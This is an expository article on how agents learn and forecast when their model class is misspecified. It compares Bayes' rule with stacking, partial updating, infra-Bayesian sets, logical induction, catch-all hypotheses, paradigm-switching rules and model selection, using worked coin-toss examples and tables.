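A weight of 54% is a parameter of a forecasting method, so it does not measure anyone's confidence in the 0.75 coin. One advantage is that the stacked forecast does not change if someone adds a second copy of the 0.75 hypothesis. A Bayesian who gives all three hypotheses equal priors would raise the first forecast of heads from 0.5 to 0.58, although the copy adds no information. The disadvantage is that stacking does not show which of two theories is better supported.

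Stacking is also slow to discard a useless hypothesis. If the true coin is the 0.75 coin, its stacked weight after 100 tosses averages only about 97%, because whenever there are fewer than 75 heads, giving the other coin some weight improves the fit. Bayes' rule would typically give odds of more than 10²³ to 1 in favor of the true coin. Stacking needs stable data as well. On the sequence of doubling runs, the share of heads swings between one third and two thirds, and the stacked forecast swings with it.

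### Moving part of the way

Another rule reaches the same half-and-half weights one toss at a time, without storing the data. The agent works out the Bayesian weight after each observation but moves only a fraction γ (gamma) of the way toward it:

new weight = (1 − γ) × old weight + γ × Bayesian weight

Phillips and Edwards introduced this formula in 1966 to describe people who react too little to evidence. In *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) show that such underreaction can be an advantage when every hypothesis is false.

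Suppose that 90% of the agent's weight is on 0.75, so that its forecast of heads is 0.7. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the outcome divided by the forecast:

| Hypothesis | Factor after heads | Factor after tails | Average factor | Average change in the logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 1.07 | 0.83 | 0.95 | −0.057 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 2.50 | 1.43 | −0.057 |

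Bayes' rule and tempering add up the logarithms of the factors, which are equal on average for the two hypotheses when the coin is fair. Small partial steps add up the factors themselves, which favours the hypothesis with less weight. If that hypothesis is 0.25, its factor is large after tails because the current forecast gives tails too low a probability. A hypothesis therefore gains weight when it would improve the mixture's forecast, even if it fits the data no better than the other on its own. At equal weights, both factors average 1 and neither hypothesis is favoured.

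Each toss still pushes the weight one way or the other, but if the steps shrink as data accumulate, these pushes average out and only the pull remains. Bervoets and colleagues prove that the agent's forecasts then converge, with probability one, to those of the mixture with the smallest KL divergence from the true process. The proof covers independent observations with finitely many hypotheses and outcomes. The steps must shrink fast enough for the noise to average out, but their sum must be infinite so that the agent never stops learning. Steps of 1/n and 1/√n both qualify. A mixture can forecast better than every hypothesis in it. The target is the same as in a problem John Kelly posed in 1956, in which an investor divides money among assets to make it grow as fast as possible, and the resulting portfolio can grow faster than every asset in it.

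If the step size stays constant, the weight keeps fluctuating around the best mixture, with smaller fluctuations for smaller steps. For the tied coins and a step of 0.1, the weight on 0.75 has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points around one half, however long the tosses continue. With a step of 0.01, this falls to 3.5 points.

The size of the step must not depend on what the agent sees. In an example from Bervoets and colleagues, a coin lands heads two thirds of the time, but the agent considers only 0.75 and 0.25 as possible probabilities of heads. It takes a step three times as large after heads as after tails, and its forecasts settle on 0.75, no better than a Bayesian's. If an agent overreacts by moving beyond the Bayesian weight, its beliefs can jump about chaotically.

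When one of the hypotheses is true, partial updating still converges on it but may take very long. If a 0.75 coin is tossed and the steps are 1/n, the weight on the true hypothesis, moving at its average rate, takes thousands of tosses to rise from 50% to 90%. Under Bayes' rule, it reaches 90% once heads lead tails by two. A constant step adds much less loss. Massari (2020), in *On the survival of agents that under-react to information*, proves that on every possible sequence, the total log loss of an agent with a constant step γ exceeds a Bayesian's by at most log(1/w) ÷ γ, where w is the smallest prior weight. With two equally weighted coins and a step of 0.1, the excess is at most 6.9, however many tosses the agent sees.

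An agent may want its weights for something other than forecasting, such as diagnosis. Suppose a patient is ill and repeated tests come back positive two thirds of the time. A doctor believes that tests are positive 90% of the time for ill patients and 10% of the time for healthy ones. Bayes' rule makes the doctor certain, correctly, that the patient is ill. Partial updating stops at a 71% probability of illness, because a mixture with that weight reproduces the two-thirds frequency. If the doctor has the two rates reversed, Bayes' rule makes the doctor certain that the patient is healthy, while partial updating leaves a 29% probability of illness. Partial updating therefore limits both the harm from a bad hypothesis and the benefit from a good one.

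The same distinction applies to an example from Bervoets and colleagues, in which an agent thinks that diet and sleep are independent causes of health, when in fact diet affects sleep. Diet and sleep can be correlated in a mixture of hypotheses even if they are independent in each one, so the agent's forecasts become correct. Only the forecasts converge, although Bervoets and colleagues describe this as converging to the correct causal model. Diet still has no effect on sleep in any of the agent's hypotheses, and the agent can't learn from their weights how changing someone's diet would affect their sleep.

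### Hypotheses that are sets of probabilities

An agent can also use a hypothesis that gives a range of probabilities instead of an exact one. For example, "On each toss, the probability of heads is between 0.25 and 0.75" is true of the fair coin. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for artificial agents, uses hypotheses of this form. Each is a set of probability distributions, and it does not specify which one applies or how that might vary over time. This approach partly changes the hypotheses, since the new one includes every probability between the original two.

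To act, the agent values each option by its worst expected payoff over the set:

value of an action = lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set

A ticket that pays a dollar on heads is worth at least 25 cents and at most 75. The agent therefore buys it below 25 cents, sells it above 75, and does nothing in between. It won't pay 74 cents for the ticket, however many heads in a row it sees.

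The set can also cover opponents that a single probability cannot. Suppose the agent can pay 45 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the agent calls the toss correctly, but the thwarting thrower makes its calls right only 40% of the time. A Bayesian whose hypotheses are the two coins always thinks its better call has at least a 50% chance, so it keeps buying and loses an average of 5 cents a toss. The cautious agent refuses because its worst case is a 25% chance. But it also refuses when the thrower is obliging and its calls would be right 60% of the time, which means giving up an average of 15 cents a toss.

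With only one set, the agent has nothing to learn. An agent that considers several, such as 0.25 to 0.45, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.55 to 0.75, can use the tosses of a fair coin to rule out the outer two, and will then pay up to 40 cents for the ticket on heads. However, if the agent simply applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in a set and then looks for the new worst case, it may abandon a plan that it had good reason to adopt. Kosoy and Appel's rule avoids this by also tracking what the agent would have earned if the data had come out differently.

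Kosoy proved in 2024 that agents can learn in this way when they choose repeatedly among actions whose outcomes follow unknown sets. Appel and Kosoy extended the results in 2025 to a much broader range of decision problems, including a simple form of reinforcement learning. The environment may pick from the true set in any way, even in response to the agent's past choices. Their upper and lower bounds on regret differ but are close enough to show in which problems the average regret per step shrinks to zero at a reasonable rate. Appel and Kosoy do not provide a fast algorithm.

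These results still need one of the agent's sets to be true, though a true set is far easier to arrange than a true probability. They also measure regret against a modest standard, the payoff that the best action guarantees in the worst case. A wider set is more likely to be true, but it lowers that guaranteed payoff. Suppose an agent's only set for the probability of heads is 0.25 to 0.75, and it turns down a 40-cent ticket that pays $1 on heads at every toss of a fair coin. It has no regret by this standard, although each ticket would have earned it 10 cents on average.

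### Prices that efficient traders cannot beat

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, needs no true hypothesis of any kind. It treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. Each claim has a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim proves true, and the traders are computer programs that buy and sell according to their own rules. The prices must satisfy one condition:

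no efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount

The algorithm goes through a growing list of trading programs and sets prices each day so that the programs on the list gain almost nothing from trading. A trader does not have to describe the world. It can simply buy on certain days when some price is usually too low, and if the price is in fact too low, its purchases push the price up. Every price converges, because a trader could keep profiting from a price that swung forever by buying low and selling high, which the algorithm prevents.

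The theory deals with mathematical claims, so its closest counterpart to the coin is a long computation that prints heads and tails. If no efficient program can find a pattern that distinguishes the output from fair tosses, the prices for heads converge to 0.5. On the doubling runs, a short program can compute the next toss, so the prices come to follow the pattern instead of swinging between one third and two thirds.

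The algorithm needs an enormous amount of computation because it finds each day's prices by brute-force search while the list of traders keeps growing. The theorems give no usable limit on how long a given price will take to become reasonable. Unlike Solomonoff's prior or a reflective oracle, the algorithm can in principle run on a computer, but it is too slow to forecast real tosses. MIRI describes the algorithm as an early attempt at a counterpart to Solomonoff induction for reasoners who are also uncertain about mathematics.

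### Better forecasts and losing bets

The table below compares the rules on the tied coins. Its last column shows how much each rule's long-run average log loss per toss exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the coin is fair.

| Rule | Forecast of heads in the long run | Extra loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes' rule | near 0.25 or 0.75, switching forever | 0.144 |
| Tempering, power 0.1 | the same, but 100 times more slowly | 0.144 |
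| Resampled posteriors | wanders between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.045 |
| Partial updating, constant step 0.1 | hovers around 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Partial updating, steps of 1/n | converges to 0.5 | falls to 0 |
| Stacking | converges to 0.5 | falls to 0 |
| Logical induction (computed tosses) | converges to 0.5 | falls to 0 |
| Set from 0.25 to 0.75 | no single forecast | – |

Bayes' rule does worst here, but it has a defence that doesn't depend on forecasting. A bookmaker who knows that an agent will update in some other way can arrange bets that the agent considers fair but that together lose the agent money whatever happens.

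Suppose an agent gives each coin a weight of 50% and updates with a constant step of 0.1. The bookmaker can make it lose at least 11 cents however the next toss lands. Before the toss, the agent buys a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin is the 0.75 coin, with a full refund if the toss lands tails. It pays 75 cents, because the 0.75 coin has a probability of 75% given heads. It also bets 11 cents on heads at even money. If the toss lands heads, its weight on the 0.75 coin rises only to 52.5%, so it sells the ticket back for 52.5 cents. It loses 22.5 cents on the ticket and wins 11 on the toss, a net loss of 11.5 cents. If the toss lands tails, it gets its refund and loses the 11-cent bet.

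This argument relies on a ticket about which coin it is, and no toss can settle that when both hypotheses are false. Bets on the tosses themselves are different. Massari shows that a partial updater makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian with different hypotheses, each a blend of one original hypothesis and the agent's current forecast. The forecasts therefore come from a single probability distribution over sequences of tosses. If the agent prices every bet on tosses using the forecasts it will actually make, no bookmaker can be sure of beating it on tosses alone. It can still lose if it prices tomorrow's bets as though it were going to follow Bayes' rule.

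Protection against sure loss also doesn't stop a learner from losing to a competitor. Massari studies a market in which a Bayesian and a partial updater start with the same hypotheses, see the same data and value the future equally. No sequence of data lets the Bayesian drive the partial updater out. But if the true probabilities lie strictly between those of the hypotheses, and the partial updater's steps are small enough, the Bayesian's share of consumption shrinks to zero. With hypotheses of 0.4 and 0.7 and a fair coin, any step below two thirds is small enough, and for the tied coins, any step below 1 is. This result assumes a market where people can bet on every future event, and it compares only these two rules, so it does not show that real markets reward underreaction.

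MIRI is concerned with a different problem, which arises even without a bookmaker. Bayesian updating is the standard way to keep an agent's actions on Monday from working against its actions on Tuesday, and agents that update differently tend to come into conflict with their future selves. If a partial updater treats its weights as beliefs on Monday, it will judge that it is going to underreact to evidence on Tuesday, so it has a reason to commit to Bayes' rule in advance. It can avoid this conflict only if it treats the weights as settings for a forecast, as in stacking, and plans with the forecasts alone. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids the conflict by design, but the agent forgoes some bets. Logical induction offers a weaker guarantee. A bookmaker who has worked out more consequences of the agent's beliefs can still win money from it, but no efficiently computable strategy can win an unlimited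 amount while risking only a limited amount.

Reweighting the hypotheses also cannot produce a forecast outside their range. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, stacking and partial updating both end up putting all their weight on the 0.75 hypothesis, as Bayes' rule does. If heads and tails alternate, both settle at or near a forecast of 0.5, because no mixture of the two hypotheses makes one toss depend on the last.

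## Noticing that the model class is wrong and changing it

Bayes' rule never gives weight to a hypothesis outside the class, so an agent that considers only heads probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 cannot use the rule to conclude that a coin is fair. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) note in *Which misspecifications persist?* that purely Bayesian agents would therefore keep every false model class forever. To do better, an agent needs a way to notice that the whole class fits badly and a way to add a new hypothesis.

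### Checking every hypothesis against the data

A predictive check tests a hypothesis without comparing it with another. The agent picks a feature of the data, such as the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, and works out the range of values it would probably take if the hypothesis were true. If the observed value lies far outside this range, the hypothesis fails. If every hypothesis in the class fails, the agent has reason to think the class is wrong.

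Suppose 10,000 tosses produce 5,000 heads. The 0.75 hypothesis predicts about 7,500, with a standard deviation of 43, so the count is 58 standard deviations too low. The 0.25 hypothesis predicts about 2,500, and the count is too high by the same amount. Both hypotheses fail, but the posterior odds between them are still 1 to 1, as they were before the first toss.

| Heads | Chance of so few heads under 0.75, or so many under 0.25 | Bayesian weight on 0.75 |
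| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 in 20 tosses | 1.4% | 50% |
| 20 in 40 | 0.06% | 50% |
| 50 in 100 | 1 in 15 million | 50% |
| 5,000 in 10,000 | less than 1 in 10⁶²⁶ | 50% |

This procedure differs from Bayes' rule, which uses only the probability of the observed data, and only to compare hypotheses. The check tests each hypothesis alone, and it counts results that did not occur, since "so few heads" includes 4,999, 4,998 and so on. It has to count them because a low probability for the exact result is, by itself, little evidence against a hypothesis. A fair coin gives exactly 5,000 heads in only 0.8% of runs of 10,000 tosses, and it gives any particular sequence of that length a probability of 2 to the power −10,000.

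The result therefore depends on which feature the agent checks. Suppose the class does contain a fair coin, and 20 tosses alternate between heads and tails. Ten heads is the most likely count for a fair coin, so checking the number of heads reveals no problem. To detect one, someone has to think of checking another feature, such as the number of changes between heads and tails. Here there are 19 changes out of a possible 19, which a fair coin would produce about once in 500,000 sets of 20 tosses.

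Checks can also raise false alarms. An agent that applies a test at the 1% significance level after every toss will eventually reject a true hypothesis. A failed check may suggest a replacement, as an even split of heads and tails suggests a fair coin, but it does not supply one.

### The catch-all

A Bayesian can try to leave room for new hypotheses in advance by giving some prior weight to a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the stated hypotheses is true. The agent might give the catch-all 10%, say, and each coin 45%. To update the catch-all after the first toss, the agent needs the probability of the result if neither coin is the right one. The catch-all does not specify that probability, because the true source could be a fair coin, a 0.9 coin, or a mechanism that alternates. Until the agent decides how likely each possibility is, it cannot update the catch-all in the usual way.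 Abner Shimony, who discussed the idea in 1970, suggested giving the catch-all no numerical weight.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, use the catch-all to extend Bayesian learning, and call the result open-minded Bayesianism. In their example, a food inspector orders dishes at a restaurant and tests each one for salmonella. She assumes that a careful kitchen infects 1% of its dishes and a careless one 20%. Five dishes in a row test positive. If she began with even odds, Bayes' rule now gives odds of 3.2 million to 1 that the kitchen is careless. But even a careless kitchen would produce five positives in a row only about one time in 3,000. She begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive.

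Wenmackers and Romeijn add a second updating rule for such moments. The new hypothesis takes its weight from the catch-all, and the odds among the old hypotheses stay as they were. They offer several versions:

- In the "vocal" version, the catch-all has a symbol for its prior and another for its likelihood, and both symbols appear in every posterior.
- In the "silent" version, the agent states all probabilities on the supposition that the current class is right. When a new hypothesis arrives, the agent gives it any weight that seems reasonable and scales down the others.
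- In the hybrid version, the agent ignores the catch-all until a new hypothesis arrives. It then takes a prior for that hypothesis out of the catch-all's prior and updates it on all the old data.

Under the hybrid version, if the inspector assigns a prior of 1% to the strips being contaminated, the five old results raise that probability to 98.4%, and she doesn't need to order a sixth dish. The odds between a careless and a careful kitchen are still 3.2 million to 1.

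### New hypotheses that fit the old data too well

If the true hypothesis is in a standard Bayesian agent's class from the start, the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) asked whether an open-minded agent has the same guarantee once the true hypothesis is added to its class. It does if the additions eventually stop, but if false hypotheses can keep being added, none of the versions of the agent they considered guarantees convergence.

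The silent version fails because it does not restrict the weight of new hypotheses. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the agent already has the true hypothesis. Every so often, someone proposes the hypothesis that the next toss is certain to land tails, and the agent gives it a weight of 20%. Each time, the agent's forecast of tails is at least 20% when it should be 10%.

The hybrid version limits the total prior that new hypotheses can receive, but a hypothesis fitted to past data can still dominate the forecast. Suppose the coin is fair and the fair-coin hypothesis is in the class. After 30 tosses, someone proposes a hypothesis on which exactly those 30 results were certain and the next toss lands heads with probability 0.9. The fair-coin hypothesis gave the 30 results a probability of about one in a billion. So even if the prior odds against the new hypothesis were a million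 to one, the posterior odds now favor it by more than 1,000 to 1, and the forecast of heads jumps to nearly 0.9. Later tosses will discredit this hypothesis, but someone can then propose another, fitted to the longer record. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that this can go on forever even if each new hypothesis receives half the prior of the one before, provided the gaps between proposals are long enough.

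Sterkenburg and de Heide think the danger is that new hypotheses gain too much weight by fitting data that their inventors had already seen. The philosopher John Earman had worried about the opposite problem, that later theories would receive priors too small to give them much chance. De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, explains why the true hypothesis's own prior does not protect the agent. If the overfitted hypothesis had been in the class from the start, its 30 correct forecasts would have improved the agent's forecasts at the time. Because it was added later, the agent gets only the bad forecast that follows.

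Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is to give new hypotheses no credit for old data. They stipulate that a new hypothesis gave the past data the same probability as the agent did, so its weight when added equals its prior. If the total prior for new hypotheses is also limited, the agent's forecasts of the next outcome converge to the truth once the true hypothesis has been added. The new hypotheses can depend on the data in any way, as long as the rule for producing and weighting them is fixed. De Heide conjectures that forecasts of the more distant future converge too, but this remains unproved.

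With this remedy, the agent loses some evidence. The inspector would have to give the contaminated-strips hypothesis a starting probability of 1% instead of 98.4%, and would need three more positive tests to bring it above one half. If someone proposed a fair coin after 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, also with a prior of 1%, it would take about 32 more tosses for that hypothesis to become as probable as the two old ones combined, if heads and tails stayed even. The loss matters little when new data are easy to collect, but it is serious when nobody can repeat the observations. The remedy also fails to meet Wenmackers and Romeijn's aim of explaining how old evidence can support a new theory.

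Neither proposal specifies when an agent should look for new hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide suggest that a sensible inquirer would do so only when the current ones fit the data badly. The inquirer would still have to choose between the risk of keeping a poor model class and the risk of adding new hypotheses that are false.

### Rules for switching

Economists have studied agents with an explicit rule for giving up their beliefs. In Pietro Ortoleva's *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012), an agent follows Bayes' rule unless it sees an event whose prior probability was below some threshold. It then picks the prior that seems most likely given the event and updates that one instead.

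The outcome depends on how the agent describes what it saw. Suppose the threshold is 1%. If an agent with the two coins learns only that 100 tosses produced between 45 and 55 heads, it abandons its prior, which gave this event a probability of about 1 in 90,000. But if it learns the exact sequence, it abandons its prior after any 20 tosses, because even the most probable sequences, all heads and all tails, have probabilities of only 0.2% each.

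Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, avoids this problem by having improbable data lead to a switch only if a rival model class explains them better. The agent acts on one model class at a time and knows of one rival, and each class has its own prior. The agent switches when the Bayes factor for the rival (how many times more probable the data are under the rival than under the current class) exceeds a fixed threshold, and it can switch back later by the same rule.

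An agent starts with the two coins, has a fair coin as the rival, and uses a threshold of 20. It switches to the fair coin after 22 tosses if half of them are heads. If the coin is fair, the chance that the agent ever switches back is at most 1 in 400.

Switching can also go on forever. Suppose one class is the 0.25 coin, the other is the 0.75 coin, and the true coin is fair. The agent adopts 0.75 when heads lead by three and returns to 0.25 when tails lead by three. The lead follows a random walk, so the agent keeps switching. Raising the threshold to 1,000 increases the required lead to seven, which delays the switches but doesn't end them.

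### False classes that outlast the truth

Ba asks which false model classes an agent may eventually keep for good, even when a rival class is true. The class must perfectly forecast what the agent observes while acting on it, as in a self-confirming equilibrium, and the agent must have some chance of settling into that equilibrium's actions. If the forecasts stay even slightly wrong, evidence for the true rival accumulates until it passes any threshold for switching.

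Ba shows that the class has a chance of surviving against every possible rival only if the prior weight on its perfectly forecasting hypotheses also exceeds 1 divided by the threshold. The reason is easiest to see when the rival consists of the truth alone. If the perfect hypotheses have weight w, the class gives the data at least w times their true probability, so the Bayes factor for the truth can never exceed 1/w.

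A change to the game with the skilled thrower shows how such a class can survive. Suppose the coin lands heads 75% of the time after a call of heads and 10% of the time after a call of tails. Calling tails is better, because it is right 90% of the time. The agent believes its calls make no difference. It starts with equal weights on heads probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and calls heads unless tails are ahead. With probability two-thirds, tails never get ahead and the agent calls heads forever. The 0.75 hypothesis then gives the correct probability for every toss, and the Bayes factor for the truth never rises above 2. With a threshold of 20, the agent never changes its model class, and its calls are right only 75% of the time. If the first toss had landed tails, the agent would have called tails next and would probably have found that neither of its hypotheses fits.

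Overconfidence can persist in the same way, but Ba finds that many degrees of underconfidence cannot persist. Esponda and Pouzo's example of a worker whose output is (ability + effort) × rate of return illustrates the difference if we allow effort only in whole units. As before, the true ability is 1, the true rate is 4, and the worker's payoff is output minus the square of effort.

| Believed ability | Effort | Average output | Rate inferred | Best effort at that rate |
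| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 2.67 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 12 | 5.22 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 16 | 4.85 | 2 |

The overconfident worker can stay at an effort of 1, although an effort of 2 would pay more, because the forecasts of output at 1 are exactly right. The underconfident worker cannot settle on either 2 or 3. If ability is 0.3, no single rate explains the output at both levels, so evidence against that belief keeps growing. Ba concludes that underconfidence needs less outside correction.

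A false class can even displace a true one. In another of Ba's examples, a reader chooses among left-wing, neutral and right-wing news outlets. The true political state is "middle", in which half of all events favour each side. The correct class includes left, middle and right states, while the false class includes only left and right and underestimates the outlets' bias. If the left-wing outlet reports every event that favours the left and slants half of the others, 75% of its stories favour the left. A reader who has the correct class but is mistakenly almost sure that the state is "left", in which 80% of events favour the left, expects 90% of the outlet's stories to do so. The false class's left state predicts the actual 75%.

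The reader's class also contains the right answer, but the reader initially gives it so little weight that the Bayes factor passes the threshold before updating can raise that weight enough. Ba (2025) proves in the *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"* that the chance of a permanent switch to the false class approaches 1 as the reader's initial certainty about the left state grows. A lower threshold makes false classes easier to leave but also makes mistaken switches like this one more likely.

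An agent that keeps its model class permanently may still never settle on an action. In an example in the appendix, an agent chooses between actions 1 and 2, and the average outcome is 0.25 either way. The agent believes that the average outcome is the square of the difference between the action and an unknown quantity, which is 1, 1.5 or 2. The value 1.5 predicts the average outcome of both actions exactly, so the agent's beliefs converge to it. But the two actions look equally good at 1.5, so the agent's choice depends on which of the values 1 and 2 has more of the small remaining probability. Each action produces data that favour the value under which the other action is better, so the agent alternates between the actions forever.

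These results depend on the test. If the agent scores each class by the hypothesis that fits best in hindsight, some rival can always displace the current class, even a true one, as long as the rival may contain any number of hypotheses. With enough hypotheses, one will fit the chance fluctuations in the data. If the agent scores each class by its worst hypothesis, Ba shows that, under a further condition, only a class with a single, perfectly accurate hypothesis can survive every rival.

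### Corrections that make things worse

Fudenberg and Lanzani study a population instead of a single agent. Each generation inherits a model class, learns from the data the previous generation produced, and acts. Classes whose users earn more become more common. They then ask whether the old behaviour survives when a few people enlarge their class.

A self-confirming equilibrium survives every such change, because the existing class already fits the data perfectly. In other cases, a larger class fits the data better but may still lead to a worse action. Nyarko's monopolist, who underestimates both the intercept and the slope of demand, is an example. Fudenberg and Lanzani's version has many such sellers, and in one equilibrium 35 in 36 of them charge the low price of 2, which earns more than the high price of 10.

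Suppose a few sellers now allow for slightly higher intercepts and slopes. Nearly all the data come from the low price, where sales are a little higher than the old class predicts, so these sellers mainly raise the intercept. Each extra unit of intercept adds 2 to the revenue they expect at the low price and 10 to the revenue they expect at the high price. They therefore charge 10, earn less than the others, and die out. If fewer than 97% of sellers had been charging the low price, these sellers would mainly have learned from the data that customers are sensitive to price. They would then have raised the slope and charged 2, and the slightly larger class would have spread.

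A larger conceptual change can fail too. Suppose people can choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5. They pay a tax of one sixth on income up to a limit and eleven twelfths above it, but think the tax is a fixed share of income. At an effort of 5 they pay about 21% on average and assume any extra income is taxed at that rate, so they work too much, since the best effort is 4. Some people then realise that the rate may rise with income. But their data all come from incomes near the limit, where the rate rises steeply, and they assume it rises like this everywhere. They cut their effort to 3, which leaves them even worse off than 5 did, so the better idea about taxes disappears.

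A new model class can also succeed indirectly. Its users may earn less, but their unusual actions can produce data that lead everyone else to a better choice. Variety helps for a similar reason. Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest that a closed group of similar people is more likely to keep a false belief, because people with different preferences take different actions and so reveal more about the world.

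### Testing, averaging and doubt

Agents that make occasional mistakes can escape false beliefs about actions they would otherwise never try, because the mistakes eventually produce evidence against those beliefs. In *Learning Within Rational-Expectations Equilibrium*, Norman (2012) models an economy in which people and the government sometimes take each possible action by mistake and test their hypotheses at random intervals. When a hypothesis fails a test, they replace it with another chosen at random. If everyone cares enough about accurate forecasts and collects enough data for each test, the economy spends almost all of its time near a state in which forecasts are accurate and actions are nearly the best available.

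The result assumes that the hypothesis space includes the correct hypothesis for any pattern of behaviour. Suppose an agent repeatedly tests its hypothesis about the bias of a fair coin by tossing the coin 1,000 times, and replaces the hypothesis if the observed share of heads differs from it by more than 0.05. If the agent draws each replacement uniformly from all possible biases, about one draw in ten will be within 0.05 of the truth, and it will reject the correct hypothesis, 0.5, only about once in 700 tests. If it can draw only 0.25 or 0.75, it will reject its hypothesis practically every time and never find a better one.

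In-Koo Cho and Kenneth Kasa have shown how testing and averaging can favour the wrong model when beliefs affect the data. In *Learning and Model Validation* (2015), an agent keeps using a model until it fails a statistical test, and one model may come to dominate. According to Ba, which model dominates depends on how fast learning under it converges to a self-confirming equilibrium, and that speed is separate from whether the model is true.

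Their *Gresham's Law of Model Averaging* (2017) considers an investor who uses Bayes' rule to average two models of asset prices. One correctly assumes that market relationships are constant, and the other allows them to drift. Both ignore the effect of forecasts on prices. The drift model reacts more strongly to recent data, which makes forecasts, and therefore prices, more volatile. That volatility then looks like evidence of drift. An investor who considered only the constant model would learn to forecast accurately, but when the drift model is included, the constant model eventually loses its weight in the average.

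Doubt about the model class can itself produce cycles. In Giacomo Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025), an agent chooses cautiously because it fears that its class leaves out the truth. It becomes more cautious when the class explains past data badly and less cautious when the class explains them well.

In a simplified version with the coin, the agent spends each period either betting on a fair coin, which its two hypotheses misdescribe, or doing routine work whose results it can forecast perfectly. Betting adds an average of 0.144 of unexplained log loss per period, and the work adds none. The bets look attractive to the agent, but it stops betting whenever its average unexplained loss exceeds 0.036. Betting pushes the average above this limit and work brings it back down, so the agent keeps alternating and in the long run bets in a quarter of all periods. These cycles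 come from changes in how far the agent trusts its model class, and they can occur even if its weights on the two hypotheses barely move. Lanzani argues that the theory fits observed cycles in monetary policy.

### People with the evidence in front of them

A field experiment with seaweed farmers in Indonesia suggests that people can overlook a variable for years despite having plenty of data. The farmers tie pieces of seaweed, called pods, to lines in the sea, and pod size affects the yield. Rema Hanna, Sendhil Mullainathan and Joshua Schwartzstein (2014) report in *Learning Through Noticing* that 86% of the farmers they surveyed could not say how large their own pods were, and 87% would not guess the best size. Most did have views on other matters, such as pod spacing.

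The researchers then tested pods of different sizes on farmers' own plots and found that many farmers could earn more by changing the size. The farmers took part in the trials and had access to the results, but they changed their methods only after the researchers gave them a summary that pointed out the relationship between pod size and income. This is hard to explain as a shortage of evidence, since the summary used data the farmers already had. It fits the idea that pod size was missing from their hypotheses, although some farmers may also have been persuaded because the summary came from outside experts.

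In *Mental Models and Learning* (2024), Ignacio Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel report a laboratory experiment in which participants estimated the chance that a project would succeed, given a signal about it. Projects succeeded 15% of the time, and the signal was right 80% of the time. After a positive signal, the chance of success is 41%, but many people make the familiar mistake of neglecting how rare success is and answer close to 80%. Participants faced the problem for 200 rounds and learned after each round whether the project had succeeded.

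The error persisted despite the feedback. A second group, who did not know the 15% and 80% figures and had to rely on experience alone, ended up closer to the correct answers, even though knowing the figures should have been an advantage. Esponda and colleagues argue that the figures led people to a wrong method that they trusted, so they paid less attention to the results.

According to Fudenberg and Lanzani's summary, a 2022 paper by the same three researchers finds that people who meet evidence they cannot explain do make small adjustments to their models, but that these usually fail to include the correct model.

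## Choosing a model class with limited data and computation

When data, memory or computing time is scarce, an agent can make better forecasts and decisions with a small model class it knows is false than with a larger one that contains the truth. The larger class contains better hypotheses, but finding them takes more data, and using them takes more memory and computing time.

### A false line against a true curve

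Suppose that y equals 1.5x³ − 0.96x plus random noise with a variance of 1. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2011) used this curve in a simulation. An agent measures y at evenly spaced values of x between −1 and 1 and has to predict new measurements at the same points. It can choose the class of straight lines, all of which are false, or the class of cubic curves, one of which is true. It then uses the member of that class with the smallest squared error on its data.

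The noise adds 1 to the agent's average squared error whatever the agent does. Using a straight line adds at least another 0.05 or so, because even the best line differs from the true curve by that much on average, and more data cannot reduce this. Errors in estimating the coefficients add 1/n per coefficient, where n is the number of observations, so they add 2/n for a line, which has two coefficients, and 4/n for a cubic, which has four.

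| Observations | Best line's distance from the truth | Line: error beyond the noise | Cubic: error beyond the noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.051 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.051 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.004 |

With 10 observations, the cubic's two extra coefficients add 0.2 to the sloped line's error and remove only 0.044, because they mostly fit noise. A flat line, which has one coefficient, predicts better than both, with an error of 0.15. The cubic predicts better than the sloped line from 40 observations onward.

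### Three selection principles

The agent cannot calculate this table without knowing the true curve, so it has to choose a class using its data. It cannot choose by fit alone, because every line is also a cubic whose squared and cubed terms have zero coefficients. The best cubic therefore always fits the data at least as well as the best line. Statisticians correct for this advantage in three main ways, which serve different aims.

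One way to choose a model is the minimum description length principle, which selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. The length of the data's description under a hypothesis is its log loss, measured in bits. Suppose 550 of 1,000 tosses land heads. Describing the tosses takes 1,000 bits under the fair-coin hypothesis and about 993 under a heads probability of 0.55. Stating that probability adds about 5 bits, for a total of 998, so the principle selects the biased coin. With 55 heads in 100 tosses, the biased coin saves less than 1 bit but takes about 3 to state, so the principle selects the fair coin. For n tosses, stating the probability takes about ½ log₂ n bits, because the tosses determine the bias only to within roughly 1/√n. The method looks for regularities that compress the data and doesn't require any hypothesis to be true.

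An agent that cares about forecasts can instead estimate each class's error on new data. Leave-one-out cross-validation does this by forecasting each observation from all the others, as stacking does. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is a shortcut that takes the logarithm of the probability the best-fitting member assigns to the data and subtracts 1 for each coefficient. An unnecessary coefficient fits noise, which on average raises this logarithm by ½ on the old data and lowers it by ½ on an equal amount of new data, so the correction has to be 1.

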